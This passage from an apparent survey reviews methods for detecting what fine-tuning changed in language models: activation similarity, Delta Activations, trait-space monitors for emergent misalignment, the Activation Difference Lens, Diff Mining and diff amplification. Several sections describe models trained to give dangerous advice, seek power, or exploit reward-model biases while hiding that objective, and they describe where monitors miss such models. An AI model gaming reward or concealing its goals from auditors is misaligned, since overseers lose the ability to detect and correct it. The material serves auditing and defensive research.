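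For language models, activation measures and functional measures agree best when the comparison includes large differences that affect many inputs. When Ding and colleagues compared different layers, correlations with accuracy were between 0.76 and 0.91 for language models, but only 0.36 to 0.51 for image models. Agreement is weaker among language models that differ only in random seed. In the ReSi results for BERT on film reviews, the best correlation with Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.56. The corresponding figures are 0.63 for a single graph dataset and 0.45 for a single image dataset.

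The two kinds of measure give different results when a change lies in a direction that later layers ignore, as with the four points, or in low-variance directions that the classifier relies on but that barely affect CKA. In the HANS test, the models gave similar answers on the ordinary sentences of the probe set, but the activations still held some information about how they would answer elsewhere. Measuring how often the models disagreed on the same sentences might well have missed this information.

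### Choosing a measure

No measure is best on every test, so the choice depends first on which difference the user wants to find. For the last layer of a language model, ReSi's results support starting with linear CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that compares tables of distances. To find a shortcut that a model learned in fine-tuning, there is reason to add a neighbour measure, since Jaccard similarity scored 0.64 on that test, compared with 0.38 for CKA. For image models, Jaccard similarity is the better starting point.

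These rankings come from small classifiers and may not hold for a large chat model. A user who can do some training can run a similar small test. The user first fine-tunes the base model twice on the same data with different seeds to estimate the noise, then fine-tunes it once more with the change of interest to see whether a measure moves by more than that. If several measures pass, the natural choice is the one with the largest margin over the noise, provided the user then applies it to the same layer with the same probe set and activation scaling.

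Measuring output disagreement on that probe set takes almost no extra compute. If the outputs agree but CKA is low, a few extreme inputs may be responsible, and removing them will show whether they are. If the outputs disagree but CKA is high, Procrustes distance or a direct comparison of neurons is more likely to locate the change, because neither squares the variances as CKA does.

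## Controlled fine-tuning: whether a model vector shows what was taught

CKA and Procrustes distance, like the LLM DNA test on maths problems, show only how much a model has changed. If training on mathematics and training on law move a model equally far, a distance cannot tell them apart. A vector has to keep the direction of the change to show what a model learned. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) built such a vector by subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They tested it on models whose training data they had chosen.

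### Subtracting the base model

Let $h^f(x)$ be the final-layer activations of model $f$ at the last token of prompt $x$. The model vector is the average change over $N$ prompts:

$$v_f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{f}(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Subtracting neuron by neuron makes sense because the two models have their neurons in the same order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Like an LLM DNA vector, it does not change when other models are added to the collection.

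The standard probe set has five prompts with no specific task. One is a common instruction template with "Please provide a response" where the task should be, and the others reword it. Xu and colleagues chose such prompts after noticing that fine-tuned models given no real task sometimes write about the subject they were trained on. A model trained on code replied with the start of a function that tests for prime numbers, and a medical model wrote about patients who had no ill effects from their medications. But most replies were generic, so the method uses the activations, which can change even when the text does not.

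### Do models with the same training cluster?

Xu and colleagues built three pools of 15 models, one each from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each pool, they used one dataset each for law, mathematics, medicine, commonsense and coding. They split each dataset into three separate sets of 3,000 examples and trained a LoRA adapter on each set.

They measured clustering with the silhouette score. For model $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other models in its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the models in the nearest other cluster. Then

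$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart. A score of 0 means a model is as close to another cluster as to its own, and a negative score means it is closer to the other cluster. For example, a model at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 5 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.6. The table gives the average over all models in a pool.

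| Model vector | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all adapter weights in one list | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| mask of the 1% of weights that changed most | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| embedded text outputs | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Delta Activations | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The activation vectors clearly separate the five kinds of training, but they were compared with weak baselines. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Two adapters can therefore change a model identically and still have different weights. The text outputs came from the same nearly empty prompts, and a model's replies to such prompts seldom reveal its speciality. The score of 0.09 is therefore weak evidence about output vectors with better prompts, which did well in the DKPS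 experiments.

### Which choices matter

Xu and colleagues then varied one choice at a time. The scores are averages over the three pools.

| Choice | Silhouette scores |
|---|---|
| number of prompts | one 0.57, five 0.61, twenty 0.61 |
| length of prompts | one word 0.45, one sentence 0.59, three sentences 0.61 |
| content of prompts | domain-specific 0.42, encyclopedia text 0.44, generic instruction 0.61 |
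| token | first 0.22, middle 0.39, last 0.61, weighted average of all 0.64 |
| depth of layer | one third 0.51, half 0.61, two thirds 0.64, last 0.61 |
| training settings within a domain | identical 0.61, different amounts of data 0.62, different numbers of epochs 0.57, different learning rates 0.38 |

Domain-specific prompts did worst of the three kinds of content, whereas in DKPS, prompts about politics had worked best for detecting political training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that a domain-specific prompt suppresses the speciality. A maths question probably pushes the base model and every fine-tuned model towards mathematics, leaving less difference to measure. When a method embeds answers instead, a difference in what models would write about politics is visible only if the answers touch on politics. The best probe set therefore depends on whether the method records activations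 or text.

Generic prompts could also separate models within a domain. For eight medical models trained on four sources, generic prompts scored 0.66, compared with 0.53 for medical prompts. For six coding models covering three programming languages, generic and coding prompts did about equally well.

Learning rate had by far the largest effect among the training settings. When the three models in each domain used rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0004, the score for the Qwen pool fell to 0.23. The amount of training data mattered much less, even when it ranged from 100 to 10,000 examples. A large distance between models with unknown training settings is therefore not proof that they were trained on different subject matter.

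The method also worked with other kinds of training. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights instead of an adapter gave a score of 0.63. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, gave 0.93, though with only three datasets to tell apart. The hardest pool used five subsets of a general instruction collection, such as open conversations and step-by-step reasoning, and their subjects overlap. The method scored 0.41 on this pool, compared with 0.08 for embedded outputs.

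### Locating a task from twenty examples

The same method can locate a task among the model vectors. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on 20 new examples from one domain and found the cluster nearest to the resulting vector by cosine similarity. This identified the right domain in 13 of 15 cases, compared with three expected by chance. A user with a handful of examples could search a collection of models this way, even if the models had no documentation.

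Models that match are not necessarily useful together. Merging 20 random adapters for each new task, using a standard procedure and a collection of about 200 adapters for an older model, FLAN-T5, gave 34.3% accuracy. Replacing one of the 20 with the adapter closest to the task raised accuracy to 36.3%. Merging the 20 closest adapters gave only 30.3%, perhaps because similar adapters interfere with one another when merged.

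### Different base models

Two base models usually have different neurons, so their vectors are not directly comparable. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are at least a partial exception. Ten models fine-tuned from one or the other formed five clusters by domain, with a score of 0.39. This result may depend on how closely the two bases are related, since the ordinary monitors that Bakker and Louizos tested did not transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

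For bases of different sizes, Xu and colleagues replaced activations with probabilities. Their variant, Delta Meaning, samples 20 continuations of each prompt from the base model and scores each continuation $s$ by its inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

$$m_f(s)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t}\ln p_f(s_t\mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})\right)$$

The vector is again the fine-tuned model's scores minus the base model's. Any language model can assign a probability to a given text, so the 20 numbers mean the same thing whatever the architecture. On ten models fine-tuned from an 8-billion- and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, Delta Meaning recovered four of five domains, with a score of 0.32. In the original pools it scored only 0.20, while a variant based on logits scored 0.51, so making the vectors comparable across architectures loses a good deal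 of detail.

### Does a mixture add up?

If the direction of a vector reflects the training data, a model trained on two datasets should have roughly the sum of the two separate vectors:

$$v(D_1\cup D_2)\approx v(D_1)+v(D_2)$$

For mathematics and commonsense, the mixed model's vector had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the two single-domain vectors, 0.58 to the mathematics vector and 0.48 to the commonsense vector. In all ten pairs of domains, the mixed model's vector was more similar to the sum than to either vector alone. The difference between its similarity to the sum and its similarity to the closer single vector ranged from 0.015 to 0.112.

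This is weaker evidence of additivity than it looks. Suppose that the similarities are cosines, that the separate vectors $a$ and $b$ have equal length, and that the cosine between them is $c$. For a mixed vector $m$,

$$\cos(m,\,a+b)=\frac{\cos(m,a)+\cos(m,b)}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

With 0.58 and 0.48 in the numerator, the sum is closer to the mixed vector than either part is whenever $c$ is below 0.67. Almost any vector that resembles both parts will resemble their sum more. If the parts added exactly, the cosine would be 1, or at least as high as between two runs on the same mixture. At a cosine of 0.65, even the best multiple of the sum leaves 58% of the mixed vector's squared length unexplained. Mathematics and medicine came closest to adding exactly, with a cosine of 0.81 and 34% unexplained. The vectors can suggest which datasets went into a mixture, but these figures are weak evidence that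 they can show the proportions.

### Subject or dataset?

Each domain in the main pools consists of three splits of a single dataset, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the dataset's format. The mathematics examples contain worked solutions, while the commonsense examples ask what happens next in a scene, so vectors could form perfect clusters by reflecting the style of answer rather than the subject. The medical test has the same problem, because each cluster consisted of two splits from one source. A better test would be to train models on medical datasets with very different formats and check whether their vectors are closer to each other than to those of models trained on law.

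The pools are also small, and every model in them had short, narrow training from a known base, whereas public models often have several rounds of mixed training. Even with a known base, a model's vector can be used to identify what it was taught only if a labelled model lies nearby, or if another method is added to turn activation differences into words.

### When narrow training has broad effects

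A developer usually knows the subject of the training data and worries more about side effects. One such side effect is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also began to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. This is hard to detect from the training loss, and testing behaviour at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) takes a lot of compute.

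One approach looks for sudden changes in the outputs. Physicists describe abrupt changes in complicated systems with a few quantities called order parameters, but choosing them takes intuition and prior knowledge. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts an automated way of detecting such changes from physics to language models. For fine-tuning, one can compare the output distributions of neighbouring checkpoints, for instance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and look for a peak in the difference.

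A peak in the divergence does not necessarily indicate a dangerous change. Suppose the share of misaligned answers rises from 5% to 20% between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about 0.027. If the model instead switches from English to French in every answer, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is 25 times as large. To check whether a peak concerns alignment, one can label the answers as aligned or misaligned and compute the divergence between the label distributions. This divergence can never exceed the divergence between the full answer distributions, so the ratio of the two shows how much of the change the label captures. However, this method again requires someone to choose an order parameter.

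### Seven trait directions

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose seven such quantities in advance: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They measured these from activations, which avoids generating and grading text at every checkpoint.

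For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors on each side, taken from one layer of the base model. The trait direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. At every checkpoint $k$ they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations to get $\bar h^{(k)}$, and computed

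$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\big(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

The term in brackets is a Delta Activations vector computed from different prompts and a different layer. The method keeps only its components along seven directions and divides them by the size of the base model's activations.

Nghiem and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary maths problems. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They tested these predictors on three other datasets, using 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs.

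GPT-4o judged answers to 72 open-ended questions to determine the true rate. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned, and 217 did. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers are 5.6% and five are 6.9%, so one answer can decide the label of a borderline checkpoint.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
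|---|---|---|---|
| seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| main axis of the trait changes only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| seven principal components of the activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A predictor using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of directions matters. The type of predictor also matters. The top row uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A linear predictor given the same seven numbers as the top row missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones.

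A trait's name may not describe what fine-tuning changed. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, and the ranking of the traits by importance differed almost completely from model to model. A large movement along "honesty" is therefore evidence of a harmful change on these datasets, but not of dishonesty in particular.

### Harmful change or any change?

In the calibration runs, a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in movement through trait space. As models moved along it, they became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The distance a model moves does not show whether it is dangerous. Two Llama runs moved equally far along this axis, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

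To test this directly, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt. They trained every model separately on the reckless and the safe versions. The rate of misaligned answers reached 7.4% to 26.4% with reckless training and at most 0.5% with safe training. In Llama, safe training moved the seven numbers 72% as far as reckless training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others. Because only the answers differed, this is the best evidence that the direction of the change carries information about harm. The evidence was weakest for Qwen, where the monitor missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

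The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and later in four. Its main benefit is that it takes fewer resources than the behavioural test.

### How far the monitor transfers

The headline figures also come from test data fairly similar to the calibration data. All 217 dangerous test checkpoints came from two datasets of harmful advice, one of them partly medical, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left all harmful advice out of calibration but included the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the sports data, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. The calibration data had contained almost no dangerous examples from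 those three models. The monitor seems to need dangerous examples from the same model, though not necessarily on the same subject.

| Change since calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| new wording of the trait prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| training all weights instead of an adapter | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
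| Qwen2.5 14B, after recalibration | 16.4% | 0% |
| a starting model that is already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

Full training still gave an AUC of 0.93, so the predictions ranked the checkpoints well but were too low for the 6% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but finding that threshold requires graded answers from such runs. Recalibration did not fix the monitor for starting models that were already misaligned, which is a serious limitation for anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model of uncertain history.

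### Harmless data in nine languages

Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless instructions and answers with Gemini's help, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each of the nine versions. They measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful requests. The table shows compliance with the English requests after training in three of the languages.

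| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen also complied less often with harmless requests, so its lower compliance with harmful ones may reflect deterioration rather than improvement. The language of the test mattered too. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

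To see whether activations could predict these effects, Hawkins and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average activations on 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts, at a layer 80% of the way through the network. The drift is the change in that difference:

$$\Delta v=\big(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\big)^{\text{fine-tuned}}-\big(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\big)^{\text{base}}$$

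They reduced these vectors to two principal components and compared each model's distance from its base with its change in compliance on English requests.

The relationship between drift and compliance had opposite signs in different model families. In both Llama models, the smallest drifts accompanied the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small drifts accompanied more refusals, and larger ones a return towards the original behaviour. The two smallest models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, showed no consistent relationship. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest drift, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. Larger drift therefore did not reliably indicate greater danger.

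Hawkins and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how architectures resolve uncertainty after a small change. That is possible, but each correlation uses only nine training languages, and English, which had large drift but nearly unchanged behaviour, could produce much of the trend by itself. Their distance measure also ignores the direction of the change, which is what made the trait monitor work. Plots of the two components show some order in the directions, with the English-trained models apart from the rest and the Spanish and Portuguese ones often close together. The activations therefore reflected the language of training more clearly than its effect on safety.

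## Controlled fine-tuning: reading the change from activations and logits

Delta Activations can show that a model had training similar to that of its neighbours, but someone must already have labelled those neighbours. Other methods describe in words the difference between a single pair of models. They belong to model diffing, the study of what changed between two related models, and each needs both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

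### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call their five-step method the Activation Difference Lens.

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts of the kind used for pretraining, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. For each position $j$, average the difference over the $N$ texts:

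$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big)$$

3. Decode each average into tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which researchers call steering.
5. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an interpretability agent, a language model instructed to work out what the fine-tuning was for.

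The first two steps resemble Delta Activations, except that the probe set is unrelated text and the five positions stay separate. The third step uses two existing tools. One of them, the logit lens, treats a middle-layer vector as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and takes the dot product with each token's vector, so a difference that points the same way as the vector for "cake" gives "cake" a high score. This works because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector that keeps the same number of dimensions throughout. But the logit lens skips the processing that later layers would have done.

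Patchscope uses the model's later layers to decode $\bar\delta_j$. The researcher writes a prompt whose lines each repeat a token after an arrow, ends it with a question mark, and replaces the activation at the last position with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$. If the model continues the pattern, it predicts the token that best matches the inserted vector. The multiple affects the result, so Minder and colleagues had a language model choose it. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

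The table gives three examples. All the steered answers are replies to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens from Patchscope | Start of the steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| number sequences that induce a love of cats | cat, tiger, kitty | "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee" |
| risky financial advice | stocks, options, investments | "Triple the risk to make returns?" |
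| documents with false facts about baking | culinary, masterful, science | "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" |

The researchers chose the steering strength by searching for the largest multiple at which a language model still rated the text as coherent. They then embedded the answers and compared them with the fine-tuning data. Steered answers were much closer to that data than unsteered ones.

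### Thirty-three models with known training

The test used 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. They came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Kind of model organism | Number | What the training taught |
|---|---|---|
| false facts | 20 | one of five false claims, presented as true in synthetic documents |
| emergent misalignment | 6 | bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance |
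| taboo word | 6 | giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it |
| subliminal learning | 1 | a preference for cats, from number sequences alone |

Minder and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the 20 highest-scoring Patchscope tokens at each of five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning. For each group of organisms, it judged between 20% and 80% of the tokens relevant at the best position. The researchers chose the best position after seeing the scores, which raises these percentages, but they did the same for their comparison vectors.

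The interpretability agent, GPT-5, received the tokens for all five positions and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 requests. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the fine-tuning. A black-box agent received only ordinary answers to the 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. GPT-5-mini, which had the true description, graded each agent's answer from 1 to 5.

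| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| with the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% means that the agent reached a grade of 2 on all but three of the 33 organisms. A grade of 2 requires little detail. For a false-fact model, the agent could reach it by identifying the general topic, such as baking, without identifying any of the false claims. For an emergent misalignment model, it could either name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. The 30% is a better guide to how often the agent could give a detailed account.

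The claim that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at finding specific details depends on the black-box agent's 1% in that column. The contrast is less certain because it is unclear what the 1% is a share of. It cannot be a share of organisms, since one organism in 33 would be 3%. It may be a share of individual runs, since each agent tried every organism five times.

The evidence for an advantage in naming the topic is stronger. In a statistical model of the grades, which included a second agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and several graders, the lens had a clear benefit, and there was no clear difference between the agents or between the graders. The benefit varied with the kind of organism. Black-box agents did very well on the taboo models, which openly explain that they are playing a guessing game. They were at a disadvantage with models that behave normally until someone raises the right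 subject, because 50 prompts cover few subjects.

### Why unrelated text reveals the training

Minder and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by representing "this is about baking" on every input. Nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on other text. Fine-tuning then adds roughly the same vector to the activations for every input.

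Averaging picks out this constant part. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by $c$ on every input and by a further $u$ on a share $q$ of inputs, the average difference is $c+qu$. When $q$ is 1%, the average includes all of $c$ but only a hundredth of $u$.

To test whether the constant shift helps with the training data, they removed it and measured the change in the model's loss. At every token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

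$$\tilde h=h^{\text{fine-tuned}}-\frac{\bar\delta^{\top}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\big)}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

If $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, a fine-tuned activation of (5, 2) and a base activation of (1, 3) give (1, 2).

In all three models, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift did help there. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it lowered the loss on ordinary text, as overfitting predicts. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, but no more than replacing other directions did. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned Gemma model having moved so far from its base that inserting any of the base model's activations disrupts it. The evidence is therefore strong that the shift helps with the training data, but only the Qwen and Llama results suggest that it does harm elsewhere.

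A constant shift would also help explain why generic prompts worked better than domain-specific ones for Delta Activations. If a model represents its training subject on every input, a generic prompt is enough to reveal it.

### Diluting the training data

If the shift comes from the sameness of the training data, adding varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents. Adding one web document for every ten false-fact documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, no agent had an average score above 2. With twice as many web documents, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than ordinary answers were.

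In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the added documents weakened the trace much more than the belief in the false facts, so they did not simply stop the models from learning. A model can therefore hold an implanted belief without the constant shift that makes it easy to find. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the smallest dose, but the belief also declined, so the loss of the trace was partly due to weaker learning. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

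Ordinary post-training is more varied still. When Minder and colleagues applied the lens to chat tuning, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, they found little or no trace. Adapting vision-language models to a particular domain left partly detectable traces, weaker than those of narrow fine-tuning. In another test, they compared false-fact models with the original base model instead of the chat model. The difference then included all of the chat tuning as well as the false facts, yet the agents did about as well as before. The narrow training dominated the average, even though it changed what the model could do less than chat tuning did.

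They therefore object to using narrowly trained organisms as stand-ins for ordinary post-training, since a method that succeeds on these organisms may be detecting a by-product of how researchers made them. The objection applies to the lens's 91%, which does not predict how often an auditor could find an unwanted effect of a commercial model's training. It also applies to Delta Activations, because the models in that study's main pools were trained just as narrowly.

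The lens still has a use, because many people publish adapters trained on a single subject, and the experiments are realistic for these. For research on broader training, Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the organism's intended property. This removes one artefact, but web text is still a poor imitation of post-training with many objectives at once, so a method that works on the mixed data might fail on a commercial model.

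### Diff Mining: counting the tokens that rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the change in the logits instead. Some of them also worked on the Activation Difference Lens. Their method runs both models on ordinary web text and computes the logit difference for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, at every position:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

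Here $x$ is the text up to that position. The standard settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how many of the 30,000 lists contain each token and reports the 100 most frequent tokens.

Logits can reveal changes too small to notice in sampled text. In one model trained on false facts about cakes, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit for "Applied", a less relevant word, rose by an average of 0.67. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a relative increase of 2.27 makes "cake" about ten times as likely compared with "Applied" as it was before. If "cake" started at one in a million in some context, a tenfold increase would still leave it too rare to notice in sampled answers.

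Counting depends only on how the logit differences rank within a context, so a constant added to every logit in that context doesn't affect the result and need not be removed first. The method therefore works equally well on log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by such a constant. Averaging the logit differences, which seems simpler, gave noisy results or no results.

If the rankings were random, a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 0.07% of the lists. In a cake-baking model, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% and "professionalism" in 17.4%. The top 20 also included "Precision", "Frozen" and several strings of digits. The training documents read like brochures for professional baking courses and recommend butter straight from the freezer, so the list reflects their tone as much as their claims.

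Diff Mining also works on some broader fine-tuning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". This is encouraging given the realism objection, but an auditor could easily tell from the model's answers, without Diff Mining, that it now writes out its reasoning.

### Separating several subjects

A single list mixes together everything the training taught. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues arrange the positive logit differences in a table $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, keeping only the largest values in each row. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

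$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and each row of $W$ shows how strongly the topics appear in one context. The user chooses the number of topics.

They tested this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, and set the factorisation to produce five topics. One contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which match the headings of the synthetic documents. The other two grouped tokens by their form, such as lower-case word endings. The factorisation separated the two subjects, but an auditor without the training data would have had to decide which of the five topics reflected the subjects of that data. The third topic also shows directly that format contributes to the measured change,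 a possibility that the Delta Activations experiments could not rule out.

### Which method finds more?

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. The training data ranged from only false-fact documents to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as false-fact text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens earned higher grades. Its advantage matters most when the data contains a lot of ordinary text, because the lens does badly there.

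The comparison covers only one subject and one small model, and it uses the logit-lens version of the activation method, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. Kocher and colleagues also explored Diff Mining's settings on a model from the same cake-baking series, which could slightly favour Diff Mining. This is probably a minor problem, because the results were good for any list length of 100 or more, with about ten or more positions and a few hundred texts. The evidence supports Diff Mining over the logit lens for diluted training on a narrow subject, but it does not yet show that Diff Mining is better than the full activation method with Patchscope and steering.

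A harder test used an auditing game that Marks and colleagues devised in 2025. They trained a model to act on 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to hide that it was doing so. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Some teams of human auditors failed to find the hidden objective even after tens of hours.

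Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open replication based on Llama 3.3 70B and identified tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, which suggests the general theme. "Kotlin", "chocolate", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements matched particular beliefs. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

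An auditor can use such a match to decide where to look, but could not learn from "chocolate" alone that the model adds chocolate to recipes, or why. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of beliefs when they made the matches, and some are loose, such as "math" for a belief that reward models prefer answers reassuring the user that maths can be difficult. The stronger matches, such as "Kotlin", would be hard to explain by chance. The word list also contained common words such as "for" and "in", and a fair measure of its value would be how many beliefs an auditor could discover from it without knowing them beforehand.

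Diff Mining can also produce misleading clues. Mixing more web text into the false-fact training often made pornographic tokens more prominent in the method's token list. Kocher and colleagues suggest this happens because the web text contains such language and because further training on it may undo earlier suppression. An auditor who saw only the token list might conclude that someone had trained the model on pornography.

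### Amplifying the difference

A list of tokens does not show what a model would do. Model diff amplification, from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), produces whole answers by exaggerating the change that training made:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}),\qquad \alpha>0$$

The software draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this means

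$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so a token gains if training made it more likely and loses if training made it less likely. The gains multiply over an answer. Suppose training doubled the probability of each of 20 tokens in some harmful reply. With $\alpha=0.3$, amplification multiplies the reply's probability by a further $2^{0.3\cdot20}=64$, ignoring the adjustment that makes the probabilities sum to 1 at each step.

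Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, tested this on emergent misalignment. Most studies of that effect use only bad training examples, but a developer is more likely to have a few bad examples in a large dataset. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They gave the models an unrelated prompt from someone who was fed up with her husband, and had a language model judge whether the replies were harmful.

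With 5% bad advice in the training data, about one ordinary reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha=0.3$ raised this to about one in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only 89 amplified ones. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the training data contained little bad advice.

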